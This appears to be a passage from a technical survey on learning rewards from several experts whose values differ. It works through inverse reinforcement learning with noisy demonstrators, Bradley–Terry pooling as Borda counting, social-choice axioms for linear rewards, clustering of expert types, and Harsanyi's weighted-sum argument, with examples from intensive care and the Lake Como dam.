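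Like-mindedness matters for how good that average is. Judged by her own weights, expert $i$ does at least as well with her policy $\pi_i$ as with the truly best policy $\pi^\star$. Any true loss must therefore come from the noise:

$$w^\star\cdot\mu(\pi^\star)-w^\star\cdot\mu(\pi_i)\;\le\;\eta_i\cdot\big(\mu(\pi_i)-\mu(\pi^\star)\big)\;\le\;\|\eta_i\|_2\,\frac{2\sqrt d}{1-\gamma}$$

If the noise on each weight is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average length of $\eta_i$ is at most $\sigma\sqrt d$. The expected gap between the random mixture and the best policy is then at most $2d\sigma/(1-\gamma)$, or $O(d\sigma)$ for a fixed discount factor. In the example with 5 features, this bound is $100\sigma$, which is 1 for $\sigma=0.01$ and 10 for $\sigma=0.1$.

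The gap can be this large. Suppose only one feature matters, and every combination of the irrelevant features is available through some action that has only those features. Each expert overrates about half of the irrelevant features by roughly $\sigma$, so an action with just those features often looks better to her than the best action, even though it is worth nothing. In a simulated sailing task with ten features, the random mixture's return fell from 14.27 at $\sigma=0.5$ to 9.84 at $\sigma=1$, and the return of pooled IRL also fell.

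### Why more experts do not close the gap

Adding experts reduces sampling error, but each expert makes mistakes of her own, so the average stays below the optimum. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no algorithm can find the best policy even from the full distribution of what the experts do.

The construction has one state and three actions. One version uses true weights $w^\star=(1,1)$, Gaussian noise with $\sigma=1$, and the features below.

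| Action | Features | True reward | Share of experts who choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 1) | 2 | About a third |
| b | (2, −1) | 1 | About a third |
| c | (−1, 2) | 1 | About a third |

Action a is worth twice as much as either alternative, but an expert picks it only if both her weights are positive and neither is more than twice the other. Noise in her weights often breaks this condition, and she then picks b or c. Replacing the $-1$ in the table with $-\delta$ changes the width of the region where a wins. For any continuous noise that is independent across weights, some choice of $\delta$ and $w^\star$ makes experts pick the three actions equally often.

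The proof then gives each action six features, arranged in three pairs. Action a is the balanced one in the first pair, b in the second, and c in the third. A population of experts that cares about only one pair chooses each action a third of the time, whichever pair it is, but the best action is different for each pair. An algorithm given these equal shares must therefore return the same policy for all three populations, and that policy gives some action a probability of at most 1/3. If that action is the best one, the policy gets no more reward than the random mixture, even with infinitely many experts.

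### Recovering the best action from the pattern of mistakes

If the data do identify the best action, an algorithm can find it even when hardly anyone chooses it. Noothigattu and colleagues show this for one-state problems, which they call inverse multi-armed bandits (a bandit is a choice among several "arms" with unknown rewards). Let $\tilde Q_k$ be the share of experts who choose arm $k$, and let $Q(w)_k$ be the probability that arm $k$ is best under $w+\eta$. Their algorithm solves

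$$\min_w\;-\sum_k\tilde Q_k\log Q(w)_k$$

which finds the weights whose predicted mistakes look most like the observed ones. The problem is convex if the differences between each arm's features and the others' are linearly independent, so gradient descent solves it. To check whether the answer is unique, the analyst solves it again while requiring a different arm to be best. If those weights reproduce the same shares, the data cannot settle the matter.

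They tested the algorithm on the two-feature version of the three-action problem, with 500 experts and 1,000 runs per setting. At $\sigma=1$, taking the most common choice works only when $\delta$ is above roughly 1. Below that, b and c are more popular than a, so the most common choice is nearly always wrong. The algorithm already finds a in every run at values of $\delta$ well below 1. It can do so because a choice of b shows that the expert's first weight is clearly larger than her second, and a choice of c shows the opposite. Similar numbers of b and c choices suggest that the true weights lie in between, where a is best. The method fails when $\delta$ is almost zero or the noise is much larger than the weights. It also requires knowing the noise distribution, and nobody has extended its guarantee to problems with many states.

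Taking the most common choice is a majority vote, and it often works well. *Transcendence* (2024), a paper about generative models, proves that plain imitation of uniformly sampled experts cannot beat the best of them, but that a model that always gives its most probable answer can. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 on text from simulated experts who each knew only 20% of a set of invented facts. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. The experts' errors were independent and scattered over many wrong answers, whereas in the three-action problem they fall on only two. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real people often share misconceptions. Pooling can still work then, if people contribute more on the topics they know best.

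Another remedy is to record who supplied each trajectory. Beliaev and Pedarsani give each demonstrator her own deviation from the shared weights and her own consistency $\beta$. In a simulated landing task with biased and erratic demonstrators, pooled learning earned 68% of the best demonstrator's return and their method earned 128%. The likelihood alone doesn't determine how to split a demonstrator's reward between the shared weights and her deviation, so they penalise large deviations. This is sensible for like-minded experts, but it treats a real difference in values as a bias to filter out.

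### When the experts want different things

In the three-plan example, experts 1 and 2 demonstrate plan A and expert 3 demonstrates plan B. Their average feature expectations are $(2/3,1/3)$, which sum to 1. Any mixture that uses C has a higher sum, so the only policy that matches this average chooses A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3.

| Policy | Health gain (score for experts 1 and 2) | Coverage (score for expert 3) |
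|---|---|---|
| Pooled: 2/3 A, 1/3 B | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 1/6 A, 5/6 C | 0.667 | 0.417 |
| 1/5 A, 4/5 C | 0.680 | 0.400 |

The second policy Pareto dominates the pooled one, and the third is better for all three experts. Feature matching rules both out because it treats any departure from the observed average as an error, even one that benefits everybody. This does no harm with a single optimal expert, because she would already have chosen a better policy if there were one. But when several experts' favourites are averaged, there can be another policy that all of them prefer to the result. The compromise, C, is missing from the average because it is nobody's favourite and so nobody demonstrates it.

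A programme that maximises the inferred reward, instead of copying the matching policy, chooses plan A whether or not the analyst allows negative weights. Under the maximum-entropy model, a plan as good as C should be chosen some of the time. Because it never is, the likelihood keeps rising as both weights fall towards minus infinity, which would make health gain and coverage both harmful. If the analyst forbids negative weights, the best fit is about 0.85 on health gain and 0 on coverage, so the reward no longer reflects expert 3's concern. Pooling therefore produces a lottery between the experts' favourites if the programme copies the policy, and an outright win for the majority if it maximises the reward.

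An inferred reward can be misleading even if the experts share an aim. Kim and colleagues prove that a maximum-entropy fit can be wrong about the best policy by a fixed amount even when some mixture of the demonstrators is arbitrarily close to optimal.

The demonstrations A, A and B could also have come from like-minded experts. Suppose all three were noisy copies of someone with weights $(1,1)$, with $\sigma=1$. Plan C would then be the best plan, but only about 12% of such experts would choose it, so about 69% of three-person panels would include nobody who chose it. In a panel of several hundred like-minded experts, some would almost certainly pick C, whereas none would if each expert cared only about health gain or only about coverage. Three experts are too few to tell whether C is the right answer for a like-minded group or a political compromise between experts who want different things.

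### A consensus reward for intensive care

Analysts can also use a pooled reward to judge the experts it was learned from. Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, did this with intensive-care records from a Boston hospital for 4,488 patients with hypotension (dangerously low blood pressure) and 6,224 with sepsis. They grouped vital signs and laboratory results into 200 states, and treatments into four actions for hypotension and five for sepsis. They then fitted a maximum-entropy model to all the records to get a reward that represents the clinicians' consensus.

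They then scored each patient's treatment by how far it fell short of that consensus. At each of the $n$ steps, let $r_{\text{opt}}$ be the expected reward of the next state under the treatment that the fitted model prefers, and $r_{\text{sel}}$ the same for the treatment the clinician chose. The score is

$$C=\exp\Big(\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\big[r_{\text{sel}}(t)-r_{\text{opt}}(t)\big]\Big)$$

and a clinician who always follows the model scores 1. Bovenzi and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring half of the trajectories as suboptimal and fitted the reward again. Keeping 20% or 80% instead produced similar trends.

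The consensus helped show where care was uneven. In the hypotension data, Black patients stood to gain more from consensus treatment than White patients, single patients more than married ones, and patients on Medicaid more than those on Medicare. The sepsis data showed no such differences. Bovenzi and colleagues suggest this is because sepsis has clearer treatment guidelines, which leave less room for bias.

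The evidence that the discarded treatments were worse is weak. Whether a trajectory was discarded had no detectable relation to whether the patient died in hospital ($p=0.29$ for hypotension and $0.51$ for sepsis). Death is a crude measure, as Bovenzi and colleagues say, and recovery or length of stay might be more informative. Low-scoring trajectories did tend to end in worse states, but "worse" here means a lower reward under a model that the consensus itself produced. The score also covers only one step ahead, so it can penalise a treatment whose benefit comes later. And because the method discards a fixed share of trajectories, it would label half of them suboptimal even if every clinician were excellent.

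Applied to the three plans with negative weights forbidden, the procedure gives expert 3's demonstration the lowest score. Discarding the worst third leaves the two choices of A, and the second fit can explain both, but only because the expert who disagreed has been removed. Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a clear consensus exists, and that a poor first model can lead to good decisions being discarded.

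### Telling an error from a minority practice

A clinician who departs from the consensus may know something that the records omit. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), two of them from the same team, explored this possibility with the same database in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and B to the rest. All of these decisions are right, but if the dataset omits blood pressure, ordinary IRL infers that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions are mistakes.

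Benac and colleagues therefore start by trusting the clinicians. For each patient's stay, they look for the smallest adjustment to the reward that makes the clinicians' choices look optimal. For hypotension, ordinary IRL matched 63% of the treatments, and the adjustments raised this to 89%. The closer match is unsurprising, because each stay has up to 120 adjustable numbers. The average adjustment was 13.7 when the model was given only the time and 5.6 when it was given every recorded variable, as expected if the adjustments stand in for missing information. But a clinician with unusual priorities would also need an adjustment, which the method would count as missing information because it assumes one shared reward.

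The consensus itself may be wrong. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) criticise the intensive-care study for treating departures as clinicians' errors. They list five reasons a clinician might override a computer's recommendation: private knowledge of the patient, a different judgement of the same facts, lack of time or staff, a local protocol, and lack of skill. In one of their examples, 35 of 50 primary-care doctors decline to start a heart-failure drug because they aren't confident of managing it. A system that learns from the majority would stop recommending a drug that patients need.

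Clinicians rarely state their reasons, so Singh and colleagues propose inferring them, partly by comparing each clinician with peers. If 85% of highly capable clinicians accept what one clinician rejects, Singh and colleagues treat this as evidence that she lacks the skill. Consensus is still the standard, though among a smaller group, and an expert with unusual values could again look incompetent. The proposal grew out of work at a company, Altitude, which has not yet reported tests of its predictions.

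Repetition is better evidence of a deliberate practice. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) describes "practice phenotypes", recurrent patterns such as accepting more toxicity in return for more intensive treatment. To establish one, researchers would need more than a record of which physician treated whom. They would have to compare how clinicians gather information, reason and treat in similar cases, and allow for differences between their patients. A pattern that remains after this comparison is unlikely to be a series of slips, but it could still come from a false belief that the clinician applies every time.

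Pareto dominance offers a test for error that doesn't depend on how many people agree. If another treatment dominates the clinician's choice on the outcomes the panel cares about, she has made an error whatever her values. If her choice is better on one outcome and worse on another, calling it an error means taking a side in the trade-off. The test requires an agreed list of outcomes and a sound estimate of what each treatment does. Hospital records may not provide that estimate, because doctors give different treatments to different kinds of patient. In the three-plan example, the numbers are known. Expert 3's plan B passes because no other plan covers as many high-risk patients, while the pooled policy fails.

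## Fitting one reward to everyone's comparisons

Plan C never appeared in the pooled demonstrations because nobody chose it. Comparisons include it because each expert has to judge it against A and B. Pooling the comparisons means fitting one Bradley–Terry reward to all the answers, whoever gave them. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) states that this assumes all annotators are identical and every answer carries the same amount of noise.

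Experts with different values break the first assumption even if they never make a mistake. Suppose each of the three experts judges every pair of plans once, without error. Experts 1 and 2 rank the plans A, C, B, and expert 3 ranks them B, C, A, so the experts split two to one on every pair. Plan A wins four of its six comparisons, C wins three and B wins two.

At the best fit, the model predicts exactly these totals. Only differences between rewards matter, so we can make the three rewards add up to zero. By symmetry they are then $x$ for A, 0 for C and $-x$ for B, and A's four wins require

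$$3\,[\sigma(x)+\sigma(2x)]=4,\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

which gives $x\approx 0.47$. The totals match, but the individual pairs do not. A two-to-one split calls for a gap of $\log 2\approx 0.69$ between two plans. If A were 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above B, then A would be 1.39 above B, which is twice what the answers support. The fit settles in between. It predicts that A beats C 61% of the time and B 72% of the time, when the true figure for both is 67%.

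### The number of answers acts as a voting weight

Now let expert 3 answer more often than the others, without changing her mind about anything.

| Expert 3's answers | Reward, A | Reward, C | Reward, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair once | 0.47 | 0 | −0.47 |
| Each pair twice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each pair three times | −0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |
| A against C three times, other pairs once | 0.07 | 0.39 | −0.46 |

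Each plan comes first in one of the rows because the loss gives more weight to people who make more comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, write the loss as a sum over each person's list of comparisons, so a longer list contributes more terms. Expert 3 may have made more comparisons only because she had a quieter week than her colleagues, but the fit still gives her the weight of three people.

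Dividing each expert's terms by the number of times she judged that pair reproduces the first row. It also gives every expert equal weight, which should be a deliberate choice, because an official responsible for ten times as many patients might reasonably object.

### Why the fitted order follows total wins

The Borda count is an eighteenth-century voting rule that credits an option for every rival each voter ranks below it. (A later section applies it directly to policies.) Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that pooled Bradley–Terry fitting ranks options in the same way. Their setting is what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects the answers but is not an input to the reward. The identity of the person answering is one example. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of answers that favour $a$ over $b$, across everyone.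 The Borda count of $a$ is

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}p(a,b)$$

and the theorem says that $a$ gets a higher fitted reward than $b$ exactly when $\mathrm{BC}(a)>\mathrm{BC}(b)$. It assumes unlimited answers about pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward that can give each option any number at all. It also adds a small penalty on large rewards, because otherwise the best fit may not exist.

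A survey of this field by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, contains a short proof for the case without the penalty. Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives, for every option $a$,

$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)=\sum_b p(a,b)$$

The sum $\sum_b\sigma(t-r(b))$ rises with $t$, so an option with more wins must have a larger reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity to Ernst Zermelo's work on tournaments in the 1920s.

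Siththaranjan and colleagues also show how pooled fitting treats strength of preference. When experts answer without error, an option's Borda count is the share of options that an expert rates lower, averaged over experts. Pooled fitting therefore replaces each expert's scores with percentiles. This avoids the problem of scale, so tripling expert 3's weight on coverage would not change the result.

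This protects the group from anyone with extreme preferences, but it also gives little weight to large stakes. In a hypothetical example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company asks students whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most students are well off and would rather see something else, so the fitted reward for showing the information is low, even though it would help the poorer students far more than it would inconvenience the others.

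Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can always avoid this problem and recover the order of average utilities, even from unlimited comparisons. For example, if plan C were worth 0.9 to every expert, it would have the highest total, 2.7 against 2 for A. But error-free experts would give the same nine answers as before, so A would still win.

### Noisier experts can give a better fit

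The problem is much smaller when the experts make errors. Suppose the three experts answer with $\beta=1$ and the programme collects unlimited answers from each. The fitted reward for A is then 0.09 above the reward for C, and the reward for C is 0.22 above the reward for B. These gaps are close to those between the experts' average scores, which are 0.10 and 0.23. The logistic curve is nearly straight for small differences in reward, so averaging the experts' probabilities is almost the same as averaging their rewards.

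The survey states the general point in terms of distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average reward and the average reward of the option chosen. Halpern and colleagues report that, for rewards between 0 and 1 and large $\beta$, the distortion of pooled fitting grows at least linearly and at most quadratically in $\beta$. With a single answer per person, no rule can guarantee a distortion below about $\beta/2$. The problem is therefore harder when experts are consistent, but even with noisier experts, the fitted reward is close to the average of their rewards only if they all share the same $\beta$.

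### Compromises and near-copies

Counting wins favours options that many people find acceptable. If three experts rank the plans A, C, B and two rank them C, B, A, then C wins seven comparisons and A wins six, so pooled fitting puts C first, although three of the five experts think A is best. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of support over depth. They also mention the classic complaint that counting wins rewards bland options over distinctive ones.

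More awkwardly, the result depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the original three experts also compare two near-copies of plan C, and all of them rate each copy slightly below the one before. Plan C now wins nine comparisons and A wins eight, so C moves into first place even though nobody's opinion of A or C has changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a repair that gives each option a weight equal to the share of the feature space for which it is the nearest option, so that crowded options count for less. This repair requires choosing how to measure distance between plans.

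### Rewards built from features

The Borda result lets each plan have its own reward. Scoring plans that have not yet been proposed requires a formula, usually the weighted sum of features $w\cdot\varphi$. With three plans and two features, the weighted sum can reproduce the rewards 0.47, 0 and −0.47 up to a constant. The weights that do so are 0 on health gain and −0.94 on coverage.

No expert holds anything like these weights. Two of them care only about health gain, and none objects to coverage. The weights arise because the fit puts C's reward exactly halfway between those of A and B. C has the same coverage as the midpoint of A and B but 0.1 more health gain, so the weight on health gain must be zero. A must still score higher than B, which has more coverage, so the weight on coverage must be negative.

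Suppose the staff later devise plan D, with a health gain of 0.7 and coverage of 0.6. Every expert prefers D to C, but the fitted reward is −0.56 for D and −0.47 for C. A plan to call nobody, with both features at zero, would tie with A for first place.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study how often a linear reward can go wrong like this. They call the setting linear social choice: each voter ranks the options by a weighted sum of features, and the output must also be a ranking that some weighted sum produces. They test rules against two conditions:

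- **Pareto optimality:** if every voter ranks $a$ above $b$, so does the output.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and a weighted sum can produce it, the output is that ranking.

Their first theorem covers any rule that minimises a total loss, where each term depends on the loser's reward minus the winner's. Such a rule fails both conditions if the loss can fall below its value at a tie and is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. The Bradley–Terry, hinge and exponential losses all qualify. The rule fails even when it sees every voter's complete ranking, so missing answers are not the cause.

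The proof starts with options $a=(2,1)$, $b=(1,1)$ and $c=(0,0)$. A majority ranks them $a,b,c$ and everyone else ranks them in reverse. As with the three plans, the Bradley–Terry fit puts the middle option halfway, which here gives the first feature a positive weight and the second no weight. Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each option. The copy of $c$ is $(-\varepsilon,\delta\varepsilon)$, with slightly less of the first feature and slightly more of the second. If $\delta=1/2$, majority voters with weights $(1,3)$ prefer the copy to $c$, and so do minority voters with weights $(-1,0)$. But near-copies hardly change the fit, so it still gives the second feature almost no weight and ranks the copy below $c$. That violates Pareto optimality. It also violates majority consistency, because the rule could have returned the majority's own ranking but did not. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury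 and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found a wrong parameter value in the published proof, but it can be corrected and the theorem stands.

Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the failure to a limit on the weights. Disagreement between voters keeps the weights from growing, and the fit puts the limited weight on differences that are large or that come up often. A small difference on which everyone agrees may get no weight. They prove that two more flexible kinds of reward, polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks, can still violate Pareto optimality.

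With better data, linear fitting can regain Pareto optimality. Hollender and Kraiczy show that this happens, under some further assumptions, if the differences between compared pairs are all the same size and point in every direction equally often. The fitted reward can still go against a consistent majority. In the three-plan example, every pair trades health gain against coverage, so no plan is compared with one that offers more of both. If the experts had also compared D with the other three plans, the fitted weights would have been about 2.1 and 1.1, close to the experts' own two-to-one ratio. It may therefore be worth asking a few questions whose answers seem obvious.

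### A rule that satisfies both conditions

One fix is to count only the majority's answer on each pair. Ge and colleagues prove that this guarantees majority consistency, but that every linear rule based on majorities alone violates Pareto optimality for some set of voters. Without the restriction to weighted sums, Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat by a majority, satisfies both conditions.

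Ge and colleagues therefore adapt Copeland's rule. Their version, leximax Copeland subject to PO, fills the ranking from the top. Each position goes to the remaining option with the highest Copeland score, skipping any option that would leave no weighted sum able to produce the ranking so far and respect every unanimous preference. Checking an option means solving a small linear programme. The rule satisfies both conditions, and raising the winner in someone's ranking never makes it lose.

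For the three plans, the rule returns A, C, B however many times expert 3 repeats herself, but it also gives her no influence on the outcome. The guarantee covers only the plans on the list. The weights $(0,-0.94)$ also produce the ranking A, C, B, so the rule alone would not ensure that plan D is ranked correctly.

Ge and colleagues assume that each voter's ranking fits a weighted sum. Nasipuri and colleagues instead let each option's reward differ from the weighted sum by its own amount, and minimise the total difference needed to satisfy both conditions. Because these differences can't be used to predict rewards for new options, Nasipuri and colleagues also fit weights that can, with an added penalty for every violated preference. On a dataset that records who gave each answer, this produced 16% fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry fit.

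### When pooling is sound

Pooling requires only one model and no record of who made which comparison, and each expert can answer just a few questions. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling ranks options by their average utility when each option's utility varies around its average with independent noise from the same distribution, as long as that distribution is not too unusual. Normal and uniform distributions both qualify.

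Comparisons can identify the best action even where demonstrations failed to. The like-minded experts in Noothigattu and colleagues' three-action problem chose each action equally often, but if asked to compare the best action with either alternative, they would prefer it 67% of the time, and pooled fitting would rank it first. Pooled fitting isn't guaranteed to rank the best option first in other problems, because noise in a feature's weight shifts the value of every option with that feature and so isn't independent across options.

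The guarantee depends on the disagreement being noise. The most direct check is to ask people the same question again. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers 6 to 20% of the time, and more often on hard cases. If everyone shared one view and strayed from it at these rates, two people would disagree on roughly 11 to 32% of questions. Expert 3 disagrees with expert 1 on every question. If she does so again next week, noise is a poor explanation. The baseline is imperfect because some participants seem to have changed how they decided, so some of their changed answers may not be noise.

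Anyone who already suspects that two groups differ can compare their answers. Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, measure how far apart two groups' answers are, then repeatedly shuffle the answers to each question between the groups to see how large a gap chance would produce. Using a related test, they found that tastes in sushi differ by age, gender and region. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no test is reliable with only one answer per pair from each group. Their method needs at least two, so it can't be used on a panel that judged each pair once.

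Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, test instead whether any single Bradley–Terry reward could have produced the data. No such reward could have produced the two-to-one splits in the example, but the mismatch is small, and a standard chi-squared test would need about a hundred independent answers per pair for an even chance of detecting it. Data can also pass such a test when experts disagree. If half the experts ranked the plans A, C, B and half B, C, A, every pair would split evenly, and a model in which everyone is indifferent would fit perfectly. Halpern and colleagues note that distinguishing the divided experts from indifferent ones requires at least two answers per person, and that two are enough under mild conditions.

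*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) used three statistics together to try to distinguish random answers, a weak shared taste with noise, and groups with opposed tastes. Panels of five professional designers ranked images, and the paper measured how well the rankings agreed, how decisive the majorities were, and how often the majority preferences were circular. On all nine criteria, at least two of the three measures ruled out random answers. The three-expert panel is too small for this analysis. Two identical rankings and one exact reverse look like a clear faction, but three people answering at random would produce that pattern one time in twelve.

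Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a check that doesn't require knowing who made each comparison. They fit a mean and a variance for each option and compute the share of the total variation that the means explain. On comparisons of chatbot answers, the share was 0.89 when people judged helpfulness and 0.77 when they judged harmlessness, but 0.53 when the two sets were mixed. A low share shows that something is missing from the reward. The cause could equally be carelessness or conflicting preferences, and distinguishing them requires knowing who made each comparison.

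## Learning separate rewards and weighting them

If the records show who supplied each demonstration or comparison, a system can fit a separate reward to each expert. The rewards for experts 1 and 2 then reflect their interest in health gain, and the reward for expert 3 reflects her interest in coverage. The programme must still adopt one plan, so somebody has to decide how much each expert's reward counts. When the data are pooled, nobody makes that decision deliberately, and each expert's influence depends on who supplied the most data or which plans were on the list.

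### Grouping experts by aim

A single expert may supply too little data to learn a separate reward, and many records do not identify the expert. Clustering methods address both problems by sorting demonstrations into groups while fitting a reward to each group. Babeş and co-workers proposed this in 2011 and called it apprenticeship learning about multiple intentions. In 2012, Choi and Kim introduced a Bayesian version that does not require the number of groups to be known in advance.

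*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* uses a standard procedure for such problems, expectation–maximisation. It assumes $K$ types of expert, where type $k$ has weights $w_k$ and supplies a share $\rho_k$ of the demonstrations. Starting from a guess, the procedure computes the probability that demonstration $\tau_i$ came from type $k$:

$$q_{ik}=\frac{\rho_k\,P(\tau_i\mid w_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\rho_j\,P(\tau_i\mid w_j)}$$

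where $P$ is the maximum-entropy model. It then resets each $\rho_k$ to the average of $q_{ik}$ over all demonstrations and refits each $w_k$, counting demonstration $i$ in proportion to $q_{ik}$. The two steps alternate until the estimates settle.

Suppose the procedure has found a health-gain type and a coverage type, with shares of 2/3 and 1/3 and $\beta=5$ for both. The model then gives someone who picks plan A a probability above 99% of belonging to the health-gain type. For someone who picks plan C, the probabilities are 76% for the health-gain type and 24% for the coverage type. She may value both features and like C best, but with $K=2$ the model has no type that values both, so it treats her choice as a mistake.

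The grouping also affects which plan wins when the programme adds up the rewards. If it gives the two groups equal weight, plan C wins with a total of 1.1, against 1 each for A and B. If it weights the groups by size, A wins. If an analyst sets $K=3$, experts 1 and 2 might end up in separate groups, and equal weights would then favour A again. The 2026 paper lists such redundant clusters among the risks of a wrong $K$, along with forcing distinct behaviours into one distorted reward.

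The same method also infers hard constraints that apply to every type. It marks a state that no demonstrator visited as forbidden if forbidding it raises the average log-likelihood by more than a threshold. The test used a small grid and unlabelled routes from two types of traveller, one who prefers grass and one who prefers rock, neither of whom may enter water. The mean squared error of the inferred constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods that assume a single type.

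The clustering itself explains little of that advantage. Over 50 runs, the error was 0.0267 with one type and 0.0233 with two, while the standard deviation between runs was above 0.03. The method also marked some dry squares as forbidden because nobody had happened to cross them. It could likewise forbid plan C, a compromise, merely because it is no expert's favourite. With $\beta=5$ and the experts' true weights, ruling out plan C raises the average log-likelihood of the choices A, A and B by 0.11, which is above the threshold of 0.05 used in the 50 runs.

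The paper leaves open how to combine the separate rewards. This may be enough for its intended application, cancer treatment, because patients share clinical limits on toxicity but receive separate treatments, so each can have her own weights.

### The dam on Lake Como

An analyst may also need to divide one person's history into periods. Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues (2020), in *Handling Non-Stationary Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the operator who controls water releases from Lake Como in northern Italy. Holding water back secures the supply for users downstream, while releasing it early leaves room for the next flood. The operator's priorities changed over the decades under outside pressures, so a single reward for the whole record would not describe the priorities of any one period.

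Nobody can experiment with a real lake, and a good model of one may not exist. Likmeta and colleagues therefore extended a method from Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020), in *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning About Multiple Intentions*, that works from the records alone. It begins by fitting a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$ to the recorded decisions. It then estimates, from the same records, how a small change in each parameter would alter the feature expectations. If the operator's policy is the best one for her weights, no small change can improve the weighted total, so

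$$\sum_j w_j\,\nabla_\theta\,\mu_j(\theta)=0$$

and the method looks for non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that come closest to satisfying this condition. It also allows for uncertainty in the estimated slopes.

In an invented example, suppose that releasing slightly more water would improve flood protection by 2 units and worsen supply by 1. An operator who is content with her present releases must then give supply twice the weight of flood protection, or 2/3 against 1/3. The extension to changing priorities searches for the dates at which the weights shift and fits a separate reward to each period. Researchers later inferred trade-offs between flood control and water supply at the lake, and these closely reproduced the observed operation. Ramponi, Likmeta and their colleagues also clustered motorway drivers by how they drive and Twitter users by what they repost.

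The Como operator had already combined the competing interests that an aggregation rule would otherwise have to combine. People on the shore fear floods, farmers downstream need water, and the inferred weights describe how the operator balanced these concerns. A controller that maximises this reward reproduces that balance, which means that the operator and whoever was putting pressure on her at the time have chosen the weights. An analyst who finds that the weights shifted must decide which decade's weights to use.

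### The weighted sum

With a separate reward for each of $n$ experts, the most common way to combine them is to choose the policy that maximises

$$W(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,V_i(\pi)$$

where $V_i(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under expert $i$'s reward and $a_i$ is a positive weight. This is convenient because the weighted sum of several rewards is itself a reward, so the programme can use any ordinary planning method. The result is also never Pareto dominated, since a policy that was better for one expert and no worse for the others would have a higher sum. In the three-plan example, equal weights give A a total of 2, C 1.7 and B 1.

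Many rules besides a weighted sum avoid dominated policies. The economist John Harsanyi gave a stronger argument for weighted sums in 1955, when he showed that anyone who accepts three premises must rank policies this way.

The premises concern lotteries, such as tossing a coin between plans A and B. Harsanyi assumed that each individual ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility. This assumption is already built into IRL, which defines an expert's return as an average over chance. He also assumed that the group ranks lotteries by the expected value of a score $W$. Finally, he assumed that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is.

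The proof is short. By the last premise, two lotteries that give every expert the same return must have the same $W$, so $W$ depends only on the list of returns $(V_1,\dots,V_n)$. If the programme chooses lottery $\pi_1$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi_2$ otherwise, the other two premises make every $V_i$, and also $W$, the corresponding average of its two values. A function that always turns averages into averages is linear up to a constant, and therefore

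$$W(\pi)=b+\sum_i a_i\,V_i(\pi)$$

Harsanyi's premises so far do not guarantee positive weights. That requires a further premise, that the group must favour any change that helps one expert and harms none.

The premise about the group's ranking has drawn the most criticism. Suppose the panel consists only of experts 1 and 3, the only plans are A and B, and the two experts count equally. Each plan has a total of 1, and so does a coin toss between them. By Harsanyi's reasoning, the toss is no better than letting expert 1 decide. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a toss gives both people a chance, so a group may reasonably prefer it. Such a group violates the premise, and no weighted sum can represent its ranking.

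The indifference premise leaves out the recipients. If two call lists give every expert the same return, the programme must regard them as equally good, even if one of them never reaches a particular district. The premise also assumes that the experts agree on what each policy will do. Desai, Critch and Russell showed in 2018 that when experts hold different beliefs about the environment, a Pareto optimal policy cannot use fixed weights and must shift weight over time towards the experts whose predictions turn out to be correct.

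Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, note that the utilities must also be correctly specified. A policy that maximizes a sum of badly inferred rewards may not be Pareto optimal for the actual people.

A programme that cannot randomise should also be cautious because the weighted sum can rule out a compromise that the experts might well have accepted. Suppose plan C offered only 0.45 on each feature. Neither A nor B would dominate it, yet no weights would select it, because either A or B would always have a higher weighted sum. This would not matter if lotteries were possible, since a coin toss between A and B would give every expert 0.5.

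### Putting the experts on one scale

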